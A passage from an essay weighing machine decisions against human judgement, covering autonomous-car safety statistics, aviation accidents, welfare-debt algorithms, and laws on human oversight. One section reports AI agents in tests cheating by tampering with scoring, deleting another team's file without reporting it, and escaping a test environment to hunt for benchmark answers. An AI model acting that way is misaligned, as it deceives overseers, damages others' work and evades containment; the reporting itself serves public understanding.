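This chance falls to 5% when 0.012*n* reaches 3, which takes 250 million miles. Driving that far without a death would give 95% confidence that a fleet's death rate is lower than the human one. Each death increases the distance needed for the same confidence.

| Deaths on the record | Miles needed for 95% confidence of a lower rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 250 million |
| 1 | 395 million |
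| 2 | 525 million |
| 3 | 646 million |
| 5 | 876 million |

Waymo's cars have driven more than 250 million miles and have been involved in fatal crashes. Zipper reports two in the first 127 million miles, neither of which Waymo directly caused. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports another death in Dallas in August 2026, after the period in Waymo's data. A car hit a man, who then struck a Waymo in the opposite lane.

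Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, told Zipper that two deaths in 127 million miles is worse than the human average of one in about 80 million. The observed rate is higher, but average drivers would have had about 1.5 deaths over that distance, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The true rate could be anywhere from one-sixth to nearly five times the human rate.

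Raifman's division also makes Waymo look worse by comparison because it divides deaths in crashes involving Waymo cars by Waymo's miles alone, while the national rate counts each death once and divides by the miles of all vehicles. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each car has crashed after 100. The national figure also includes fast rural roads, where crashes are more often fatal than on city streets, and this makes Waymo look better. A proper comparison would correct for both differences.

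It may take a long time to show that a machine is safer than a person, even if it is. If its death rate were half the human rate, it would have to drive about 1.7 billion miles to give researchers a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference. Koopman gives similar estimates of about two billion miles in Zipper's article and one billion in The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*. Waymo agrees that it can't yet draw conclusions about deaths alone.

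Much the same crashes cause serious injuries and deaths, so the fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely, though not certain. Liu suggests that taxi passengers may fail to wear seat belts, in which case a crash that a driver would survive could kill a passenger.

### When a crew followed the controller

For decades, airliners have carried a machine with the authority to tell pilots how to avoid a midair collision. The traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS) exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and calculates how soon they will be dangerously close. It first warns the crew, and if the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, which is an instruction to climb or descend. When both aircraft have TCAS, the units coordinate by radio so that one aircraft is told to climb and the other to descend.

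On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL cargo jet were on course to collide near Überlingen in southern Germany. The Swiss controller, who was working alone at two screens, noticed late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, the Tupolev's collision-avoidance system (TCAS) instructed its crew to climb, while the cargo jet's TCAS instructed its crew to descend. The cargo pilots followed the TCAS instruction, but the Tupolev's pilots followed the controller, who repeated his instruction without knowing about those from TCAS. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

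The two aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. The controller's instruction might also have worked if the cargo jet had stayed level, so the accident doesn't show simply that the machine was right and the controller wrong. Nor had the Tupolev's crew simply ignored a clear procedure, since German investigators criticised the international rules as incomplete and partly contradictory. A year earlier, a Japanese airliner had narrowly missed another after its captain also followed the controller instead of TCAS.

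In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations body that sets aviation standards, stated explicitly that pilots must follow a TCAS resolution advisory immediately, even if a controller says otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must stop giving that aircraft instructions that would change its path. Pilots usually still fly the manoeuvre themselves, so TCAS is formally an advisory system, but they have almost no discretion to reject its advice.

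The rule exists because the crews have only seconds to act and can't negotiate with each other, and the two machines have already coordinated the manoeuvres. The same reasoning doesn't apply to diagnosis, because a doctor who rejects a machine's answer doesn't disrupt what another doctor is doing at the same moment.

### One faulty sensor on the 737 MAX

Crews on the Boeing 737 MAX had good reason to overrule the machine but found it extremely hard. Boeing had added software called MCAS that pushed the aircraft's nose down when it appeared too high, because a wing loses lift at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two sensors to measure that angle, but MCAS used only one at a time.

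In October 2018 a sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down and the captain pulled it back up more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. In March 2019 another false reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which crashed, killing 157 people.

Human intervention worked on the Lion Air jet's previous flight. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit helped the crew deal with the same fault, and they switched off the motor that MCAS controlled and landed safely. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the next crew had to diagnose an unfamiliar fault while several alarms went off at once. The Ethiopian crew knew about the switches and used them, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail by hand, and they turned the motor back on.

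After the first crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration estimated that without a fix the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, or roughly one every three years. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The second crash came less than five months after the first.

The repaired MCAS compares both sensors and does nothing if they disagree by too much. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and pilots can always overpower it with the control column. Each change corrects a weakness that could be seen from the design alone. The original software had no access to the second reading, so Boeing had built in a broken-leg case, in which a formula goes wrong because it lacks a decisive fact.

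So Überlingen and the MAX are poor arguments for always obeying machines and always letting people overrule them, respectively. A company that wants a machine's decision to take priority has to show that the machine's inputs are reliable and that the machine will detect when they aren't. If the company relies on a person to catch the remaining faults, it also has to test whether ordinary crews can do so in the time available.

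### One rule, hundreds of thousands of debts

The pilots of the 737 MAX knew within seconds that something was wrong, but errors in public administration can continue for years because each person affected sees only their own letter.

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan used software called MiDAS to decide whether people had claimed unemployment benefits fraudulently. The state later reviewed 40,195 fraud findings that the software had made by itself and found that 85% were wrong. Staff had played some part in another 22,589 findings, and 44% of those were wrong. In total, about 44,000 findings were false. The state demanded repayment with penalties of up to four times the disputed sum, and took money from people's wages and tax refunds.

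Accusations that involved staff were wrong about half as often, but the cases weren't assigned at random and the two groups may have differed in other ways. Still, 44% of the accusations involving staff were wrong, which shows how little a human check can achieve when staff start from the machine's accusation. These percentages are shares of the accusations, so they don't measure how much real fraud MiDAS caught or missed.

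One cause was that employers reported wages by the quarter and the software could spread them evenly over the weeks. Someone who worked for six weeks, lost the job and then claimed benefit would appear to have been earning while claiming. The software also sent questions to online accounts that many people no longer checked, and took a failure to reply as evidence of fraud.

Australia made nearly the same mistake on a larger scale. Its scheme, known as Robodebt, ran from 2015 to 2019 and compared welfare records with annual income from the tax office. Welfare payments depended on income in each fortnight, so the scheme divided the annual figure by 26.

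Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefit for the other 13 fortnights. Her average over the year is A$1,000 a fortnight. If benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$300, using that average reduces her entitlement by A$350 in every fortnight she claimed. She receives a demand for A$4,550, although she had no income in those fortnights and owes nothing. The method is right only for people with steady incomes, but people who move in and out of work are the most likely to need benefits.

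Australian officials had previously used averaging mainly to find cases worth investigating. It was a crude method, but staff then asked for payslips or contacted employers before demanding money. Under Robodebt, the department based the debt on the average unless the person could produce evidence against it, sometimes from jobs held years before. The department went from about 20,000 cases a year to about 20,000 a week.

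In 2019 the government conceded in court that averaging alone could not establish a debt. The Federal Court later found that the government had unlawfully raised at least A$1.76 billion in debts against about 433,000 people. Some of these people may have owed something, so the figures do not give an error rate. Working out how many did would require the fortnightly records that the scheme did not use.

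Both schemes show why a machine's errors can be worse than the same number of human errors. If an agency handles 100,000 cases a year and its staff make separate mistakes in 1% of them, it will make about 1,000 mistakes every year, and supervisors can find some by checking a sample. If a program instead has a 1% chance each year of developing a fault that spoils every case, the expected number of mistakes is also 1,000 a year, but most years have none and a bad year has 100,000. Several clean years would therefore be weak evidence that the program is safe.

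Taxis that run identical software can also fail at the same time. Zipper reports that many Waymos stopped at once and blocked major junctions when the power failed in San Francisco in December 2025. Shared software also means that one correct repair fixes every car, but the school-bus recall shows that a company has to check that the repair worked.

### AI agents that can do the work and still cheat

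AI agents do many kinds of work, and their failures can be harder to spot than a taxi crash, so the best figures on them still come from tests. The Remote Labor Index gives agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. When the index appeared in 2025, the best agent managed 2.5%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3% by November 2026. That is very fast progress for about a year, though the agent still fell short of the professional on most projects.

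A client also needs to know whether the agent did the work honestly. The security company Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with how their work is scored. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent told to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

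Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 such scenarios for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and, according to Faisal, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%. These rates come from tests and may not carry over to everyday use, but a gap this large is unlikely to be an artifact of the test.

A buyer can't reliably tell from a model's ability how often it cheats. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both had a cheating rate of 4.1% in Gray Swan's test. But on the Remote Labor Index, which measures success at professional work, Fable scored 41.3% and Opus 21.3%.

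Cheating can also make an agent look more capable than it is. InternetUA reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test. If they had found the answers and nobody had noticed, their score would have gone up.

If Fable's two rates carried over to 1,000 ordinary projects, about 587 results would fall short of a professional's work, and the agent would have cheated on about 41. A client could find many of the weak results by looking at them, but the cheating would be harder to find because work that has wrongly passed a check looks finished.

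## Does better performance justify removing human judgement?

A client who knows that an AI agent sometimes cheats has good reason to keep checking its work. But if a machine has long made better decisions than people without cheating, the argument for letting it decide alone has four steps.

1. The machine makes fewer or less costly errors than the people who now decide.
2. Anyone who makes decisions about others owes them the more reliable decision.
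3. People who can override the machine make its decisions worse on average.
4. So the machine should decide alone.

The first two steps alone are also compatible with giving people the machine's advice and letting them decide. There is good evidence for the third step in some fields, such as bail, where nine in ten judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than the risk score. But an average can hide useful exceptions. The car parts merchants, for example, did better than the stock software on products with growing sales. If a company can identify such cases beforehand, it should allow overrides there and restrict them elsewhere. The conclusion follows only where nobody can tell in advance which overrides will help.

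### Defenders of the machine

The American psychologist Robyn Dawes made the moral case for formulas over human judgement in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). He showed that even a crude formula, which adds up a few relevant facts with equal weight, often predicts better than experts do. He described overhearing a young woman complain that a psychology department had rejected her on mere numbers, without an interview. She asked how they could know what she was like. Dawes answered that they couldn't, and that an interview wouldn't have told them either. Her grades summarised more than three years of work, and he thought it conceited, and therefore unethical, to suppose that half an hour's conversation would reveal more.

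Dawes added that making an exception for one person harms another. If a department has 20 places and admits someone with a low score because an interviewer noticed a special talent, it turns away someone with a higher score, who may have had an equal talent that nobody looked for. This argument is strong wherever places are limited, but weaker in diagnosis, where ordering one more blood test for a patient takes little from anyone else.

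In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein emphasise inconsistency. They asked underwriters at an insurance company to price the same risks. Executives expected two underwriters' prices to differ by about 10%, but the median difference was 55%. The average squared error of a set of judgements is

bias² + noise²,

where bias is the average error and noise is the standard deviation of the errors. Suppose the right premium is $1,000. Underwriters who are right on average but vary with a standard deviation of $200 have an average squared error of 40,000. A rule that always charges $1,100 has an average squared error of only 10,000, although it is wrong every time.

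Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein don't recommend handing every decision to algorithms. They expect people to keep rejecting algorithms that aren't nearly perfect, and much of their book is about improving human judgement.

The computer scientist Pranav Rajpurkar and the cardiologist Eric Topol start from the disappointing experiments on advice and argue in *Beyond Assistance* (2025) that radiologists and machines should have separate roles instead of working together on the same scan. A hospital could, for example, have the machine report the straightforward scans and radiologists report the complex ones. This applies the four-step argument to some cases and leaves the rest to human judgement.

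In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues that insisting on explanations for a machine's answers at the expense of accuracy could harm patients. He points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and that nobody is certain why lithium steadies patients' moods. Doctors used both drugs because they had evidence that they worked. London also wants evidence that a machine is accurate at the specific task.

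### Is the measured task the whole decision?

A machine can be better than people at the task researchers measured and still be a poor choice to make the decision. Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, objects that Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein treat bail as a prediction of whether the accused will abscond or reoffend. This leaves out how serious the charge is and how jail would affect the accused's dependents.

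Defenders of automated decisions can reply that people should write down the missing aims, as UPS did when it added penalties for routes that drivers couldn't use. A legislature could decide how much more risk to accept from a defendant with young children, and a program could apply that limit in every case. The public could then see and criticise the choice, which is harder when each judge weighs risk against family circumstances privately.

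Tasioulas doubts that there is always one right balance of values to write down, because some values can't be measured on a common scale, and several decisions may be reasonable without any being best. If he is right, some of what looks like noise is acceptable disagreement. But this is little comfort to a defendant who is in jail because a stricter judge happened to be on duty. Tasioulas accepts that treating like cases alike is also a value, and he doesn't think either consideration always outweighs the other.

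The reply also fails when nobody can measure what matters. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the law professor Aziz Huq (2020) is generally sympathetic to machine decisions, but he would not use them where there are too few past cases or no sound measure of the result. He cites critics of teacher-rating software who argue that no well-defined number captures what a teacher contributes. He also excludes decisions with an ethical component, which covers much of what courts do.

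### When the right answer depends on the patient

An advance care plan records the treatment someone would want if illness left them unable to decide. It often covers whether staff should attempt resuscitation if the patient's heart stops. For a frail patient, resuscitation may bring a few more weeks of life, or broken ribs and a death in intensive care. Two patients with the same prognosis can reasonably make different choices, so even a perfect forecast of survival would not be enough to decide whether to attempt it.

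A machine could instead try to predict what the patient would have chosen. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) cite evidence that human proxies, usually relatives, get patients' wishes wrong in about a third of cases. In their study, 15 people in Singapore trained an agent built on the language model GPT-4o, tried it on five resuscitation scenarios, and agreed with it 86.7% of the time.

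This doesn't show that the machine outperforms people. The participants had told the agent about their preferences before it answered, and no relative attempted the same scenarios. The participants were also imagining their future illnesses, and people sometimes change their minds when they become ill.

If larger studies found the machine to be the better predictor, however, the second step of the argument would require a hospital to follow it instead of the patient's daughter. Many patients would not want that, because they care more about who decides than about accuracy. Christina Puchalski and colleagues reported in 2000 that more than 70% of the older or seriously ill hospital patients they studied would rather have their family and doctor decide about resuscitation than have staff follow the patient's own stated preferences.

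But patients can also choose the machine. Six of the 15 people in the Singapore study could not name anyone they would trust as a proxy, and Sim and colleagues note that the decision may then fall to a public guardian who is a stranger. Participants suggested that the agent could, for example, help them think through their wishes, defend those wishes in a family dispute, or act as a proxy with a person's final approval. The objection from personal values therefore supports letting patients choose who or what decides for them rather than banning the machine.

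### When conditions change

A machine's past record can be a poor guide to its future performance when a hospital gets a new scanner, a new disease appears or the mix of patients changes. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 cases a month, and the machine makes 40 errors where the staff would make 60. Then conditions change, and the machine makes 100 errors a month where the staff would make 70. Using the machine prevented 20 errors a month before the change but adds 30 a month after it, so eight months of the new conditions would cancel the benefit of a full year under the old ones.

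People also perform worse in new conditions, and hospitals measure their doctors' performance less often than their machines'. When covid-19 appeared, no doctor had experience of it. Correcting a machine is also usually quicker than retraining thousands of doctors. In the example, the machine is still the better choice if the hospital notices the change within a month or two.

A hospital can take people out of individual decisions, but it still needs their judgement to find out whether the machine is working. It has to keep establishing the right answers for a sample of cases, which usually requires a person to examine patients or read scans without relying on the machine. Ferrario and colleagues warn that a good overall score can hide failures in particular groups of patients, so the sample also has to be large enough to reveal them.

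### When everyone uses the same machine

Even if a system makes fewer errors than the people it replaces, using it for every decision can leave some people worse off. Suppose a qualified applicant applies to ten employers, each of which has a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting her. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is about one in ten million. If all ten instead use the same program, which wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants, each employer halves its error rate, but one qualified applicant in ten is rejected by all of them.

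Real employers share many prejudices, so the figure for human judgement is much too favourable. But the problem doesn't depend on the exact numbers. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved that firms can make worse hires as a group when they all adopt the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than each firm's own judgement.

One remedy is to give rejected applicants a second assessment from a system that makes different mistakes. This would keep much of the gain in accuracy without bringing back human decisions. It may be difficult in practice, because products from different companies often rely on the same few language models. Similarly, a patient who seeks a second opinion at another hospital may be assessed by the same software again.

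### When people can no longer take over

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers tend to automate the easy parts of a job and leave the operator to handle emergencies. The operator then has to do the hardest work with less practice. The Polish colonoscopy study suggests that something similar may happen to doctors, although it can't show how much skill they lost.

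An organisation can pay people to keep practising. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have their pilots fly by hand when conditions were suitable. If the machine is better, each case used for practice gets a less accurate decision. A hospital could mostly avoid this problem by having staff practise on old scans with known answers.

Some services don't need a person who can take over at once. If the software for diabetic eye screening fails, a clinic can usually postpone the test for a week with little harm, but an emergency department can't wait to diagnose a suspected stroke. The more urgent the decision, the more the hospital should spend on keeping its staff able to make it without the software.

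### Who is responsible for a machine's mistakes?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named the *responsibility gap* in 2004. We usually hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they could control it and foresee its behaviour. A machine that learns may behave in ways its manufacturer could not predict, and its operator may be unable to control it. If it then harms someone, Matthias argued, there may be nobody we can fairly hold responsible.

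Robert Sparrow applied this argument to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Suppose such a weapon deliberately kills soldiers who are surrendering. Its programmers may have warned the army that it could make unexpected choices. The commanding officer did not choose the target, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Sparrow concluded that using the weapon would be unethical, because a just war requires someone who can justly be held responsible for the deaths.

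The gap is narrower for diagnosis. A clinic that buys a system with 87% sensitivity knows it will miss about 13 of every 100 cases, but not which ones. The manufacturer and the clinic can agree beforehand who will pay for the harm. The American Medical Association adopted a policy in 2019 that developers of autonomous medical AI should accept liability for its failures and insure themselves against them. The maker of the eye-screening system IDx-DR had already agreed to do so.

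Compensation doesn't give a grieving family anyone to blame, but it would be hard to defend leaving decisions to a less accurate person just so that there is someone to blame. If doctors' errors in a group of hospitals killed 20 patients a year and a machine's would kill ten, leaving the decisions to the doctors would mean ten more deaths a year. Sparrow's argument is stronger in war, where an army sets out to kill and the victims never agreed to the risk.

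Leaving a person in charge can also misplace the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

A crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 fits her description well. A self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. American investigators blamed Vasquez's inattention, but also criticised Uber for poor safety procedures and for failing to guard against drivers' complacency. Vasquez did neglect her job, but it was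 one that Uber had designed and that people are known to do badly. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, while Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act gives some of this responsibility to the companies that make and use high-risk systems. Under the European Commission's current text, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, monitor it, interpret its output and stop it safely. The amount of oversight depends on the risk, the setting and how independently the system works, so Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every decision. If a system identifies people at a distance, for example from their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although national or EU law can waive this for police and border authorities.

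These duties don't apply yet. DLA Piper, a law firm, explains that many of the Act's high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the high-risk rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 in listed areas, which include employment, education and the administration of justice, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law covers.

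### Is there a right to a human decision?

Some lawyers and philosophers think people have a right to a human decision even when a machine would be more accurate. Huq tests four possible grounds for such a right and rejects them all.

Huq considers accuracy first. If machines make fewer errors, a right to an accurate decision supports using the machine. He takes seriously the possibility that a machine's errors may fall more heavily on one race or sex, but going back to human decisions can leave the same inequality and add more errors.

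Another possible ground is that people want to take part in decisions about themselves and give their reasons. Huq doubts that taking part is valuable enough in itself to support a general right. In American criminal law, for example, he thinks the right to a lawyer mainly protects a defendant's choice of who will speak for them. People also object that machines judge them by statistics about other people, but Huq replies that humans often do the same when they make decisions.

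The last ground is the effect on society. Machines make it cheaper for a government to use its powers, so it may use them more, as Australia did when Robodebt multiplied the number of debt cases. Huq shares this concern but doubts that individuals can solve it by each claiming a right. He thinks regular audits would be more dependable. He suggests a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a right to a human one, using the term loosely to mean a decision that avoids flawed training data and meets common standards of performance. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* describes the underlying idea as a right to better decisions, whether people or machines make them.

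Tasioulas defends human decisions by comparing cancer diagnosis with criminal sentencing. A patient may care only about getting the most accurate diagnosis, but a defendant also has an interest in how the court reached the sentence. Tasioulas thinks reciprocity among fellow citizens would be lost with a robot judge, even if its sentences were less biased and more consistent. A human judge is subject to the same laws as the defendant and has to answer for the sentence in a way a machine can't.

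This also limits London's argument about aspirin. A patient can reasonably take a drug when nobody knows how it works, because she wants it to work and a trial has shown that it does. A prisoner who asks why he is in jail wants to know what entitles the state to keep him there. An accurate prediction is at most part of the answer, and explaining how the software calculated it wouldn't supply the rest.

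Huq and Tasioulas disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Huq would leave ethical questions to people, and Tasioulas sees little objection to machine diagnosis. They differ most over bail, sentencing and welfare, which Huq treats as predictions that a machine could make better and Tasioulas treats as choices between competing values. Both can be partly right if a machine estimates the risk and a person decides what the state may do about it. But the final choice would then return to the judges whose overrides did so badly, and a court would have to show that the other values they protect justify the errors they add.

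Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, also reject the idea that human flaws justify letting machines decide. They argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. That is a reason to look beyond error rates, but people who make this argument still have to show that overworked officials give these considerations any attention.

One possible compromise is to let people appeal a machine's decision to a person. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, propose an individual right to challenge machine decisions, modelled on the legal right to a fair procedure. Such a right might have helped in a case Huq retells, in which an automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman applying for housing assistance. The mistake was discovered only because one conscientious official looked into it.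 With a right to contest the result, people like Taylor wouldn't have to depend on finding such an official, though it would help only those who knew they could appeal and had the time to do so.

### Europe's rule on automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, comes closest to a right to a human decision. As Huq quotes it, the article gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian employees in Brussels, describes this as a general ban with listed exceptions, such as when a contract requires the decision or the person gives explicit consent. In those two cases, the person can still ask for human intervention and challenge the result.

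The word "solely" leaves a large gap, because an organisation may try to escape the rule by having someone approve whatever the machine recommends. European regulators have said that a token human check is not enough. In 2023 the EU's highest court narrowed the gap by ruling that an automated credit score can itself be the decision if lenders rely heavily on it. But Tech Policy Press' *Human in the loop systems are no panacea for AI accountability* says there is no guidance on how to judge the quality of a human review after the decision.

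In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 to make automated decisions easier, including by letting companies automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that this would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. In March, EDRi welcomed an early draft from the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, because it appeared to drop the change (*Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). The Council announced its agreed position on 21 October (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). The EU institutions must now negotiate, so the existing Article 22 remains in force for now (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

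The United States has no general equivalent, but some courts have set limits. The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that a risk score may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. Some states have gone further and banned particular uses. Reason reports that Illinois bars AI from providing therapy and bars therapists from using it to make independent therapeutic decisions. Such a ban applies however well the machine performs, so it would need a justification other than the machine's current error rate.

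### Health insurers and the doctor's signature

American states have made their most specific rules about health insurers, which often must approve a treatment before paying for it. Under a California law that took effect in 2025, only a licensed doctor or another qualified health professional may deny, delay or change care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. Texas bars automated systems from making such denials, even in part. An Arizona law in force since July 2026 requires a medical director to review each denial individually.

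These laws restrict automated denials but let insurers automate approvals. That makes sense if a wrong denial does more harm than a wrong approval. A patient who goes without cancer treatment may die, while an unnecessary scan mostly costs the insurer money. The insurer also profits from wrong denials, so a machine it chose and tuned may make too many of them. Appeals are a weak protection. The health research organisation KFF found that people with federal marketplace insurance appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims in 2023.

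A doctor's signature may not add much protection either. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had selected the requests, and the doctors signed the denials in batches. Cigna said the process was meant to speed up payment for routine tests and did not deny anyone care. Nobody can assess a patient's medical needs in 1.2 seconds. Arizona requires an individual review to prevent this, but a state would have to check how long reviewers spend on each request and how often they disagree with the software to know whether such a rule works.

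State insurance laws also don't cover employers that pay their workers' medical bills themselves, as most large American employers do.

### Does required oversight work?

Ben Green (2021), of the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people mostly can't notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes, as the policies require. He argues that the policies still make officials feel safe in adopting a bad algorithm, and let the agency and its supplier shift responsibility for the harm to the staff who use it. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) adds that overseers often have many cases and a tight schedule.

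AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) describes Nevada's plan for a tool that drafts rulings on unemployment appeals from the hearing transcript and evidence. A human referee would then sign or revise each draft. The state hoped to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. If a referee can't reread the evidence in five minutes, the ruling may contain reasons that no person has worked through, and the claimant would get very little human judgement even though a referee signed the ruling.

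Green's objection is strongest against policies that merely require a person to be present. Oversight has sometimes worked. An off-duty pilot saved the Lion Air jet on the flight before its crash, and doctors in Bangkok had chosen a safer treatment than the one Watson recommended. A person who usually makes small errors worse may still stop a disaster. Comparisons of average accuracy give little weight to rare rescues, and a study with a few thousand cases may contain none. So the evidence on overrides is a good reason to restrict routine changes, but it doesn't justify removing an emergency stop.

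Green would replace reliance on individual overseers with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that its proposed human checks work. The public would review and approve the justification through a democratic process before the agency could start. Dane County's randomised trial of its bail score is close to the evidence this would require, and its results would have given the county good reason to hesitate.

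The main difficulty with requiring a trial and public approval is that a small agency may not have enough cases for a trial, and a slow approval process could leave people with bad human decisions for years. A sensible rule would require less evidence when the potential harm is small and reversible. Public approval also can't guarantee fairness, because a majority may approve a system whose errors harm other people.

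### What the public accepts

In a Pew Research Center survey published in February 2023, 60% of Americans said they would be uncomfortable if their own health care provider relied on AI to diagnose disease and recommend treatment. Only 38% expected AI to improve patients' health, while 33% expected it to make things worse. These figures may be out of date, since OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 230 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health and wellness. That suggests many people are willing to consult a machine about their health, though not necessarily to let it make the decisions.

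Experiments have found several reasons why people are reluctant to rely on machines. Chiara Longoni and colleagues (2019) offered students a free stress assessment by either a doctor or a computer, and told them that both were equally accurate. Of those offered the doctor, 40% signed up, compared with 26% of those offered the computer. In further experiments, people resisted medical AI more when they saw themselves as unusual, which suggests they feared a machine would overlook what was special about them. This fear is sometimes correct, as in a broken-leg case, where a rare fact that the machine doesn't take into account changes the right answer, but people probably overestimate how often that happens.

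Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) found that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes were less willing to use it, even after seeing it predict better than a person. In a later experiment, people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. A hospital might therefore make an algorithm more acceptable by allowing small or rare overrides, which would do little to reduce its accuracy.

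Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray (2018) found that people disliked machines making moral decisions in medicine, law, driving and war, even when the results were good. People were more accepting when the machine only gave advice. But Sim and colleagues cite research in which people facing a possible loss were more willing to delegate to AI, because they thought it had no selfish motives.

Public acceptance matters for practical reasons. A test helps nobody if patients refuse to take it, and a government that ignores strong opposition may lose public trust. Acceptance can also help a claim become law. Shany (2023), who studies the proposed right to a human decision, finds that people have justified new human rights by citing broad political support, along with moral claims and an analysis of the problem. The right could therefore gain legal recognition even if Huq is correct that its philosophical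 grounds are weak.

But people can accept a harmful system because they don't know about its errors, or reject a good one because its errors are more memorable. Huq describes how, in 2018, Flint, Michigan, stopped using a program that was very effective at finding dangerous water pipes. Under pressure from residents, the city went back to having people choose where to dig, and workers found far fewer dangerous pipes per hole. The residents had good reason to distrust officials after the city's water had poisoned them, and some may have wanted certainty about their own pipes more than an efficient search. But the change may have left families with dangerous pipes waiting longer.

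People are reluctant today, but The Regulatory Review suggests that they may in time demand that governments use AI to make decisions. Neither attitude would make a bad machine or a worse human decision acceptable. It also matters who bears the risk. A patient who insists on a human doctor takes most of the risk of extra errors herself, but when voters insist on human judges, most of the people who may be jailed for months by mistake are not the voters who insisted.
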